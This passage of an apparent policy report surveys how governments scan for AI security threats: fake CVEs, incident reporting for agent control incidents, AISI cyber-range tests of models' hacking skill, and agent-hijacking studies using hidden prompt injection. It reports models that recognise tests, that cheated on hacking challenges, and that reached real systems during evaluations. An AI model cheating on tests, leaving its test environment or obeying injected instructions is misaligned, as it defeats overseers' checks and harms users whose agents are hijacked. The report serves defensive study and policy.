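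Some vulnerability reports describe flaws that don't exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reported that the security company JFrog had examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs had still reached the US government's official database. Because a flaw can be assigned a CVE number without being real, an analyst should look for confirmation from whoever maintains the software, or for steps that a tester can repeat.

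AI also finds real flaws faster than people can process them. Participants at a July forum said that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean greater risk, and that defenders should give more weight to whether attackers can reach and exploit a flaw (CVE Program, 2026). To adapt, NIST wants to rebuild its National Vulnerability Database for AI-powered research, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). The US clearinghouse for coordinating patches, now called Gold Eagle, has met more doubt. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) found experts who thought the government had oversold it but who expected it to help somewhat in deciding what to patch first.

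### AI companies' threat reports

A company that runs a popular model can see some of what attackers ask the model to do, so it may notice a group practising a technique weeks before any victim does. Several companies publish reports on accounts they have caught misusing their models.

Government bodies rely on this kind of material. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, includes two recent cases from industry reporting. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign that broke into devices with stolen passwords. In June, investigators described an attacker whose AI agents read security research for new techniques, tried them against security products in a test environment and reported which ones got through. The second case is the more useful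 signal because it suggests that criminals too can shorten the time from published paper to working attack.

However, both are AI-enabled attacks, and threat reports generally reveal more about misuse of a company's model than about attacks on its customers' AI systems. If a criminal hides instructions in a supplier's invoice and a customer's agent follows them, the model's developer may see nothing unusual. Developers also can't see what people do with freely downloadable models on their own computers. And each company chooses what to publish, so its reports may describe only the attacks it stopped.

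An analyst reading such a report should separate what the company observed from what it inferred. For example, the company can document that certain accounts asked for help with a piece of malware, but the claim that a foreign government directed them is usually an inference. The report is more useful if it includes technical details that another company can check against its own records.

Governments could ask for information that companies do not report. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular government interviews with employees of leading AI developers, hotlines with specially trained staff, and auditors who work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. Interviews are the cheapest of these and could reveal a concern long before anyone would write a formal report, but employees may say little if their managers choose who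 attends.

### Incidents

Incidents are the best evidence that an attack matters, but they usually come after research findings and vulnerability reports. Many never reach an agency in a recognisable form. For example, a company may discover that someone stole its invoices but have no record of the text its AI agent read. It will then report an ordinary data theft, and nobody will learn that a hidden instruction in that text caused it. Analysts therefore need to know whether investigators established the cause of an incident or only guessed at it.

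In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They cover control incidents, in which an agent breaks its operator's rules without anyone directing it to, and control near-misses, which presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

Suppose a company tests an agent by asking it to fix a program, and the agent finds a password and uses it to enter a system outside the test. This is a control incident, or a near-miss if a monitor blocks the login at the last moment. If the agent tried to log in because hidden text on a web page told it to, the agencies count the action as instructed by the attacker and don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition leaves out prompt injection and deliberate backdoors, which belong with ordinary cybersecurity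 incidents. An agency that wants to track attacks on AI has to collect both kinds of report, especially since the first report may arrive before anyone knows why the agent misbehaved.

The agencies advise companies to prepare for reporting before anything goes wrong by setting criteria for incidents and near-misses, scoring their severity and opening a channel for outsiders to report problems. When an incident occurs, the company should collect and keep the evidence and shut down the unwanted activity. It should also coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. These practices are voluntary, and the agencies still list severity scores as a subject for future work, so companies may rate similar incidents differently.

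More guidance is likely. After its May workshop on AI incidents, NIST said its future tasks included updating its general incident response guidelines, working on information sharing, and clarifying who is responsible for what.

### Should companies have to report?

Some people want the law to require what the October practices only recommend. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out a detailed proposal for the United States, modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable), a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if the developer had claimed that the model can't help a non-expert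 find and exploit software flaws, evidence that it had done so would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed.

Under Ortega's proposal, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and internal documents to find the cause, and then require all relevant developers to improve their security. This would give government much more power than the October practices do. The proposal also applies to models already released to the public, while the practices mainly concern training and testing.

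Britain may legislate too. In October the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would consider how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near-misses under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It has yet to settle the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would do the reporting. The AI Security Institute took a softer position the same day, writing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

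One objection is that a 24-hour deadline takes engineers away from containing the incident, and that a broad definition could overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. Ortega replies that the rules would impose little burden on developers whose systems don't threaten national security. A short first notice with details to follow would also help. The reply is convincing for a handful of wealthy developers, but much less so if the duty extends to every business that uses an AI agent, which is where many hijackings will happen.

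Companies also worry that a report could be used as evidence against them in court. This worry might lead them to investigate less, or to make such modest claims in their national security cases that few events could weaken them. Aviation offers a partial solution, because American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages but still lets victims sue on other evidence. Lawmakers could protect AI incident reports in the same way, and officials could review the national security cases for claims too weak to be useful.

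The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. A report may describe an attack that nobody can yet stop, or reveal how an unreleased model works, and a government database of such reports would attract spies. The agency can restrict access to the full report and, once developers have had time to respond, publish only the method of attack. If it publishes nothing, the report will be no more useful to standards committees than classified intelligence.

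For horizon scanning, the best argument for a legal duty to report is that voluntary reports come only from companies willing to send them. If reports of hijacked agents double, an agency can't tell whether attacks have doubled or more companies have started reporting. Experts seem to want more sharing, though not necessarily a legal duty. The more than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranked information and incident sharing second among AI security priorities for importance, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness.

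A duty to report only serious incidents would still miss the weak signals that horizon scanning is meant to catch. The United States requires reports of aviation accidents and also runs a confidential, voluntary system in which pilots and others describe mistakes and close calls. The same combination would suit AI, with large developers legally required to report serious incidents and a protected channel for reports from everyone else.

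### Logging a signal

However the reports arrive, an agency needs a way to record them so that colleagues can find and compare them later. A short procedure is enough:

1. **Trace the report to its origin.** Ten news stories about one company's discovery are one piece of evidence. The same goes for a government report that repeats it.
2. **Merge reports that describe the same mechanism.** If hidden text hijacks four different email assistants in the same way, the log needs one entry with four affected products. Keep the original reports, in case the causes later turn out to differ.
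3. **Grade the source and the claim separately.** Intelligence analysts have long used a scale from A to F for the reliability of a source and from 1 to 6 for the credibility of what it reports. A respected laboratory can publish a doubtful result, and an anonymous tester can be right.
4. **Give the entry an owner, a next step and a review date.** Otherwise it will sit in the log until an incident reminds someone that it was there.

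An entry for the Amazon flaw might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | A prompt makes an AI agent skip human consent and run code |
| Origin | Amazon's CVE record, August 2026 |
| Affected products | Strands Agents Tools before version 0.8.5 |
| Used in attacks | None known to CISA on 25 August 2026 |
| Grade | B2: usually reliable source, probably true, no independent reproduction logged |
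| Fix | Upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later |
| Open question | Can agents built with other tools also switch off their own approval checks? |
| Owner and next step | Agent testing team to try the same method on five other products |
| Review date | Three months after entry |

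## Testing AI models to find threats before attackers use them

The signals an agency logs have usually been discovered by someone else, and trying the attack is often the quickest way to find out how much a signal matters. Governments also test models when they have no signal, because it is better to learn from a simulation than from a real attack that a new model can break into company networks. Developers run similar tests, but they have a commercial interest in the outcome, and most can't see secret intelligence on what attackers are trying to do.

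Governments run two kinds of tests on AI models. Capability tests measure what a model can do to others, such as whether it can break into a simulated network. Subversion tests measure how easily an outsider can turn a model or agent against its own user, for instance by hiding an instruction in an email. A model too weak to hack anything may still follow every instruction it finds on a web page. Capability results matter to anyone with a computer network, while subversion results matter most to the companies that build and run AI systems.

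### From puzzles to simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots and then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

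Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real intruder must chain dozens of steps across many computers. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) added that the challenges were unrealistic and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from first access to final goal.

One of these, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testers group the steps into nine milestones, give the model standard hacking tools and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the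 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. The observed success rate doubled, but if the two versions were equally good, a gain at least this large would still occur by chance almost one time in five. There is stronger evidence of progress in the later version's results on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

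AISI also estimates models' "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Newer models have since beaten the earlier projections, so an agency that plans its tests around such a trend has to keep checking it.

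### The Zero Energy range

The Last Ones had no active defenders and little defensive software, so a model that solved it had shown only that it could attack a small, weakly protected network it already had access to. AISI needed a harder target, so it spent five months designing, building and securing one called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

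*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate parts for corporate systems, management and research. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software automatically checks individual computers for malicious activity.

Earlier ranges contained a route AISI had planted for models to find, but Zero Energy has none. The models began with a network connection and no login details for the company's systems. AISI gave them only the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part, and no human helped them.

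All three models that AISI tested came from OpenAI. The results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and the press reports on them were as follows:

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No runs | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between a model that always failed and one that succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

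The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had never seen this behaviour in its ranges before. A defender therefore can't predict what such a model will try just by listing the techniques that attackers already use.

AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's framework, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, which is close to what Zero Energy tests.

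#### What the range left out

AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't measure what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Nobody monitored the network or responded to alarms, so a model faced no penalty for a clumsy, noisy attack. AISI also turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the computers had no security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

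The range's misconfigured router probably matters more. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, a stage the designers had meant them to complete. AISI would have to fix the router and repeat the runs to find out how much this helped the models.

Other omissions made the test harder than a real attack, or at least less realistic. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and contained none of the forgotten old equipment that many intruders use to get in. A human expert could have steered the models, and a larger budget might have made them more effective. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, but not of their chances against a company with an alert security team.

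Some evidence comes from outside the simulation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reported that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real products, including a widely used database system. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using a range of models to test a staging copy of its own research platform, and reported that its staff found and fixed several real problems this way. Finding flaws in real software is only part of an intrusion, but these results make it harder to dismiss Zero Energy as a product of an artificial setting.

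### How the result became a warning

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, ending on 13 November 2026, before OpenAI released the model. On 1 December, AISI published the results and the NCSC issued a public warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Eighteen days is very fast for government publishing, and it probably helped that the NCSC already knew the range's design. But OpenAI had launched the model about two weeks before the warning.

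The NCSC had to turn a result about one invented company into advice for every organisation in the country. Its main judgement, quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), was that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that did not meet the government's basic security schemes. It cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and thought that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

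This judgement goes beyond what AISI measured, since nobody had tried the models on a sample of real British companies. It rests on the reasonable assumption that many real networks have weaker protection than Zero Energy. But "a proportion" could mean 2% or 60%, so nobody will be able to check later whether the NCSC was right. The NCSC's separate threat assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028.

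The NCSC advised organisations to remove systems from the internet if they don't need to be there, patch the rest within hours instead of days, and take offline any old equipment that nobody can patch or monitor. It also wanted them to redo any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. As with the Five Eyes warning in June, little of this was new, but "within hours" is much stricter than the 14 days that Cyber Essentials, the government's certification scheme, has long given organisations to install fixes for serious flaws.

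The NCSC expected openly downloadable models to reach a comparable level during 2027. That matters because anyone can run such a model and remove its safeguards. The forecast relies on a finding by the AI Security Institute (AISI) that open models trail the best closed ones by about four to six months in hacking skill. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives the gap as four to seven months, down from six to ten. Counting four to seven months from November 2026, open models would catch up between March and June 2027. But AISI had cautioned that its comparison did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in capability, so defenders may have more time, or less if someone steals a closed model.

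### Tests of agent hijacking

Zero Energy tested AI as an attacker. The best-known government test of AI as a target is an earlier study of agent hijacking through indirect prompt injection, which NIST's AI centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published in January 2025.

The researchers used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which an agent performs everyday tasks such as managing email, booking travel and making bank payments. Some of the material the agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The agent in this study ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most capable models available.

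The strongest attack included with the test succeeded 11% of the time. The researchers then worked with British government testers to write new attacks tailored to the same model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time. Someone who had run only the published attacks would have thought the agent fairly safe.

The average success rate also rose from 57% to 80% when the researchers tried each attack 25 times instead of once. A model's answers vary, so it may comply with an attack it previously refused. An attack that works one time in 20 has a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 independent attempts, and sending 25 emails costs an attacker almost nothing.

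The researchers also added more serious goals to the test, including making the agent run malicious code and send out large amounts of a user's data. They recommended looking at each goal's results separately, because an average gives a stolen database the same weight as an unwanted but harmless email.

In September 2025 the same centre used hijacking tests to compare models. It found that agents using the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. The comparison was useful to buyers, but the centre had a stake in the result because it had a duty to promote American technology.

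All of these models are now obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents companies use today, but the lesson about test methods still applies. If a standard lets companies test their agents only against a fixed, published set of attacks, developers can train the agents to pass while leaving them vulnerable to new attacks.

### Why a test can miss a threat

Governments depend on developers for much of what they need to test models. Only OpenAI could supply GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and with its safeguards off. AISI expects to test other companies' models later, but until it does, nobody can say whether those models would also have solved Zero Energy. A company that expects bad publicity from a test can decline to take part, at least in Britain and the United States.

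TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported on government agencies' testing of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Because of how the model was hosted, the agencies had only partial access and ran only some of their tests, which made their overall estimate less certain. On 41 tasks involving flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The agencies separately found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It was sensible to report the two findings separately, because a model with modest skills and no effective safeguards may be more useful to a criminal than a highly capable one that refuses to help.

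Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a range that every new model solves can no longer show which is more dangerous. A range that no model solves is equally uninformative. Zero Energy went from being solved by no model to being solved by every new one within a few months of model releases. The Last Ones provided more warning, because testers could watch the average number of completed steps rise before any model finished. A range with no planted route has no fixed list of steps to count, so AISI gained realism but lost early warning. It could recover some of that warning by recording which parts of the network each model reaches.

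Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was probably being tested. A model that suspects a test might resist a hidden instruction it would follow in a real inbox, or hold back skills it would use elsewhere. Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. All five models in an AISI study tried to get around the rules of its hacking challenges, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did as well as its score.

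Testing can itself cause security incidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. An agency that builds harder tests for more capable models also needs stronger barriers to keep those models away from real systems.

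Attackers may not be using the capabilities that testing finds. Martin noted in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Criminals may lack access to the best models, or may earn enough with old methods. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed.

### Advice, research or a standard

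AISI names three main uses for its research: informing policymakers, helping developers fix their models, and turning findings into best practices, standards and protocols. A single result can serve more than one use, but each requires different evidence.

An agency should issue advice when waiting is dangerous and defenders already have measures that would help. It doesn't need to be certain of the threat, because being wrong would do little harm. If the NCSC has overestimated what the models can do, the companies that followed its advice will still have fewer exposed systems.

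More research makes sense when a result may depend on how the testers set up the test, or when there is no known defence. AISI could rerun Zero Energy with the router fixed and a security team on duty. If the models still got in but the team caught them within an hour, companies would have a reason to spend money on monitoring, but the advice would have to change if the team didn't detect them at all.

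Standards take years to write, so a proposal for one needs to address a weakness that persists across several models and their successors. It also needs a control that an auditor can check. Agent hijacking meets both conditions, even though no developer can promise to prevent it. A standard could require a company to limit what an agent may do without human approval, and to test the agent by running each attack written for it many times. Zero Energy is less useful for a new AI standard because the targets were ordinary computers, but it is a good reason to reconsider the 14-day patching limit in Cyber Essentials.

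## Surveying experts and running foresight workshops

A laboratory can only test models it has access to, against attacks someone has already thought of. To look further ahead, governments ask experts what they expect. They can interview experts one at a time, as Irregular and RAND did to rank AI security priorities, but a survey reaches more people and a workshop lets participants build on each other's ideas.

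### How a Delphi survey works

A Delphi survey is a survey of experts in two or more rounds, meant to show where they agree. Suppose an agency wants to know how likely it is that criminals will routinely hijack companies' AI agents by 2028:

1. The organisers ask 20 specialists to rate the likelihood from 1 to 5 and give a reason.
2. They send everyone a summary of the ratings and reasons, without names.
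3. Each specialist answers again. Someone who gave a 2 may switch to a 4 after reading that a colleague has investigated three such attacks, or may stay at 2 and explain what the others have missed.
4. The organisers repeat this until the answers stop moving much. They then report the typical answer and how far apart the experts still are.

Participants in a Delphi survey don't see who gave which answer, so a junior engineer can contradict a famous professor. In a real-time Delphi, the organisers keep one online survey open for days or weeks, and participants can revise their answers at any time.

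Ratings often move closer together over the rounds, which can happen because someone made a good argument or because people got tired of defending an unusual view. The written reasons help the agency tell which happened.

### How the workshops work

In a "what if" exercise, a small group combines a technology with a wider problem and asks what would follow. A group interested in AI security might ask, "What if short-staffed hospitals let AI agents order their medicines?" The group then describes a plausible version of that future, including who runs the agent and what the agent can read.

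An implication map takes the same question further. The group writes it in the middle of a large sheet, with the direct consequences around it and the consequences of those further out. In the hospital example, one direct consequence is that the agent reads emails from suppliers, so a criminal could change an order by hiding an instruction in an email. Another is that pharmacists check fewer orders, so the change might go unnoticed. Organisers usually ask groups to consider political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental (PESTLE) effects, because a group of engineers would otherwise list mostly technical ones.

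A scenario workshop starts with an extended description of a future in which several trends have combined. Participants invent a person who lives in it, work out how the trends affect that person's life, and then take the attacker's role and look for things to exploit.

### The CRANE exercise

The Cybersecurity Research and Networking Environment (CRANE) is a British academic network funded by a public body, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. It used most of these methods between September 2025 and May 2026 to decide which research to fund. The exercise covered all of cybersecurity, with AI as one of nine categories.

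Joinson and colleagues began with existing lists, including those of the consultancies Gartner and Deloitte, the engineering association IEEE, and the American and British research agencies DARPA and ARIA. This let them cover a wide range of technologies with little effort, but a threat that none of those organisations had noticed was unlikely to be among the 63 technologies that the experts saw.

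#### Two rounds of survey

In the first round, 89 people started the survey and 44 finished it. (*Navigating Uncertain Futures*, a slide presentation on the project (Joinson, 2026), gives 45.) All but one were based in the UK. At least 37 were academics or researchers, and only two described themselves as practitioners. Such a group knows which problems are scientifically interesting, but probably knows less about what criminals find profitable or what a company can afford to fix.

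Respondents ranked the technologies within each category by their likely impact on cybersecurity over the next ten years. Those who couldn't decide where a technology belonged were told to leave it where it was. This gave technologies near the top of the initial list an advantage, unless the software shuffled the list for each person.

The categories also differed greatly in size. AI had 15 entries, while digital systems and society had three. The researchers generally kept a technology if its average rank was better than 3.5 or if at least 10% of respondents put it first. But every technology in a category of three would pass this test, because its average rank couldn't be worse than 3. The researchers knew this and compensated by treating small categories more harshly and large ones more leniently. Cryptocurrency, for example, was in a category of three but didn't reach the second round.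 The adjustment was reasonable, but it means the researchers' judgement decided some of the results.

They kept 32 technologies, five of them in AI: agentic AI, artificial general intelligence, AI-written software, AI companions and AI-based medical diagnosis. (The report's summary mentions 26 technologies, but its appendix lists all 32.) Federated learning did not make the list, although it raises an obvious security question. It lets many devices train a shared model without handing over their data, so an attacker who controls some of the devices can send poisoned updates.

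The second round drew 26 responses. The experts scored each technology from 1 to 5 on how much new security research it needed and how far adversaries could exploit it. A coding error left driverless cars out of the survey, so the researchers asked ten people to score them separately. All five AI technologies tended to score high on both questions.

In a classic Delphi survey, the same people see the first round's results and answer the same question again. In its second round, CRANE asked a new question and invited its whole mailing list as well as the first-round volunteers. The exercise was therefore more like two linked surveys, and it can't show whether anyone changed their mind after hearing the others' arguments. The question about exploitation also combined two kinds of threat. An expert could give agentic AI a 5 because attackers will hijack other people's agents, or because they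 will use their own. Only the first would be a reason to write a standard for securing agents.

#### Workshops, themes and gaps

CRANE held two workshops in London in March 2026, one on AI with 21 participants and one on robotics and automation with 19. Five people attended both. Participants warmed up by inventing newspaper headlines from the future, then worked in small groups through "what if" questions and implication maps. Each group then filled in a form listing the security implications, existing tools and research still needed.

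An independent researcher and a member of CRANE's leadership analysed the notes and sheets. They arrived at seven themes: trust in information, control over AI infrastructure, security that adapts to changing systems, technology inside the human body, ownership of data through life and after death, robots in everyday places, and governance and inequality. They also identified five research gaps:

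- **AI trust and verification:** how to check where AI-generated content came from and whether it is authentic.
- **Adaptive cybersecurity:** how to verify and monitor systems whose behaviour changes after release.
- **Human-centred systems:** how to secure implants and protect people from manipulation.
- **AI infrastructure:** how to trace the origins of models and datasets, and how to protect data centres.
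- **Governance and accountability:** who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

Attacks on AI systems come up mainly under adaptive cybersecurity, where participants named prompt injection, unpredictable agents and slow data poisoning as critical vulnerabilities. Specialists already knew about all three, but a funder may still find it useful to learn that a mixed group considers them important. A standards committee would learn little about how to stop them.

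#### The agreement between two simulated coders

To decide which gaps mattered most to each theme, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude act as two coders. One was to look for what each theme's core problem required, and the other for what would most reduce the worst risks. Each rated all 35 combinations of theme and gap as strong, moderate or emerging. Their reported agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.953.

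Cohen's kappa measures how often two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 35 combinations and three possible scores, a kappa of 0.953 means the coders disagreed about exactly one combination.

The same model produced both sets of scores from the same text, using the same definitions of strong, moderate and emerging, so their agreement is less remarkable than it would be between two people. It shows that the model was consistent, but consistent scores could still misrepresent the workshops. Some combinations were also easy to score. For instance, the theme of adaptive cybersecurity scored "strong" with the gap called adaptive cybersecurity.

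A person checked the scores, and CRANE used the resulting matrix to help develop its first funding call, although Joinson and colleagues wrote that their most valuable insights came from the surveys and workshops. Two human coders working separately could have scored the 35 combinations in an afternoon, and their agreement would have been better evidence for the scores.

#### Dates that had already passed

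The report lists technologies with the period in which each should reach mainstream adoption. That period is 2030–2035 for both agentic AI and AI-written software.

Both were already in wide use when the report came out in June 2026. Programmers routinely had AI write code, and companies were giving agents access to email and internal systems. Two months later, Amazon recorded the flaw in its agent tools that let a prompt skip human consent. For security, the important point is when enough organisations use a technology to make attacking it worthwhile. Agents had already reached that point, although "mainstream" is vague and someone could argue that most small businesses will not rely on agents until the 2030s.

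Two AI tools, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, drafted these dates, and the researchers edited them. The researchers didn't ask the experts in the survey when any technology would arrive. But a reader who finds the dates in a report based on expert surveys will naturally assume that experts agreed on them. A standards committee that made that assumption, and expected to need three years to write a standard on agents, might see no reason to start before 2027.

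### ENISA's threats for 2030

ENISA ran a larger exercise in 2022 that started from trends in society instead of a list of technologies. HSToday's *Supply Chain Compromise and Disinformation Rank High* put its length at eight months, and the workshops and interviews took place from March to August. Mattioli, Malatras and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Emerging Cyber Security Threats and Challenges for 2030*, describe how it worked:

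1. The team collected about 120 trends, each with at least two reliable sources.
2. Six workshops, one for each PESTLE category and each with five experts, discussed the trends. Every expert voted for three, and the groups placed the trends on a grid of likelihood and impact.
3. The team built five scenarios, each from five trends drawn at random from those the experts had prioritised.
4. Groups of two or three cybersecurity experts each took a scenario, invented a character and wrote a short science fiction story about that person's life. They then looked for threats from the attacker's side. If a group got stuck, the moderator drew a card suggesting, for example, a motive or method for the attacker.
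5. ENISA's experts scored the resulting threats and ranked 21 of them.

Drawing trends at random stopped the organisers from building scenarios around the threats they already had in mind. It also produced some odd mixtures, such as biased AI, satellites and mass extinction in a single scenario. Only one of the 25 trends specifically concerned AI systems, and it covered problems such as bias, safety and privacy, so the experts had to think of attacks on AI mostly without help from the trends.

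#### How the scores worked

The experts rated each threat's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings. They added two points if the threat was novel, meaning that public debate seldom covered it, and subtracted two if ENISA had already published on it. "Abuse of AI" was rated 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood, for a score of 12. It gained two points for novelty and lost two for ENISA's earlier publication, so it stayed at 12 and ranked tenth.

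The adjustments make sense for an agency deciding what to draw attention to, but they will mislead a committee that reads the list as a ranking of danger. For example, the growth of digital surveillance and attacks using data from smart devices both scored 18, but without the adjustments they would have scored 20 and 16.

"Abuse of AI" was also a very broad category. It included tampering with training data, which is an attack on an AI system, and using AI to write phishing emails, spread disinformation and control military robots. The description doesn't mention instructions hidden in text. The workshops ended three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside research had reason to think about hijacking a chatbot. ENISA published the results in March 2023, after the technology had already changed.

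#### What the update changed

ENISA then asked experts to reassess the threats in a real-time Delphi survey, open from 25 September to 10 October 2023. It published the results in March 2024 in *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030* (Mattioli and Malatras, 2024). Of the 33 experts invited, 24 logged in at least once, and only 13 were highly active and completed the whole survey.

| Threat | 2022 rank (score) | 2023 rank (score) |
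|---|---|---|
| Compromised software components | 1 (25) | 1 (17.71) |
| Disinformation campaigns | 2 (20) | 7 (14.38) |
| Digital surveillance and loss of privacy | 3 (18) | 5 (15.34) |
| Human error and old systems | 4 (18) | 3 (16.69) |
| Attacks using smart device data | 5 (18) | 12 (12.29) |
| Poorly understood space infrastructure | 6 (18) | 11 (12.52) |
| Combined physical and online attacks | 7 (14) | 8 (14.03) |
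| Skills shortage | 8 (14) | 2 (17.20) |
| Dependence on cross-border IT providers | 9 (13) | 6 (15.12) |
| Abuse of AI | 10 (12) | 9 (13.22) |
| Unpatched and outdated systems | 15 | 4 (16.21) |
| Natural disruption of digital infrastructure | Outside top ten | 10 (12.99) |

The two sets of scores are hard to compare because the 2023 scores leave out the adjustments for novelty and earlier publication. The 2023 scores are also based on averages, which reach 5 only if every expert gives a 5, so the highest scores were almost bound to fall. Mattioli and Malatras suggested that the lower score for compromised software components might reflect better security, but the change of method could explain it equally well.

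Abuse of AI moved up one place because two threats fell below it and one overtook it. The experts rated its likelihood higher than before (3.86, up from 3) but its impact lower (3.43, down from 4). ENISA's table of changes mistakenly repeats the change in likelihood in the impact column, so the impact of AI abuse appears to have risen by 0.86 when it fell by 0.57.

The move from tenth to ninth means very little, because the two places were only 0.23 points apart. If the 24 experts were a random sample, the uncertainty in their average likelihood rating would give the total a margin of error of about half a point either way.

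#### When experts agree and are wrong

A separate entry, on attackers and defenders using AI in cyberattacks, stayed in 16th place out of 21. Its average likelihood was 3.19, and the experts' ratings were among the closest together in the survey. By early 2025, AI-assisted campaigns made up more than 80% of the phishing and similar deception covered in ENISA's threat report, according to Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*. By 2026, ENISA thought the most advanced models required a fundamental change in defence, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era*. The experts had been asked about 2030 and considered the threat only moderately likely, but it had become common within about 18 months.

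One participant anticipated this kind of problem and, when the survey invited suggestions for new threats, named the survey's own method. This person argued that rating how much today's threats will grow or shrink makes experts overlook threats they aren't already considering. This is a fair criticism of any survey with a fixed list, but it doesn't fully explain the mistake about AI, because that threat was on the list and the experts rated it too low.

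### What ENISA did next

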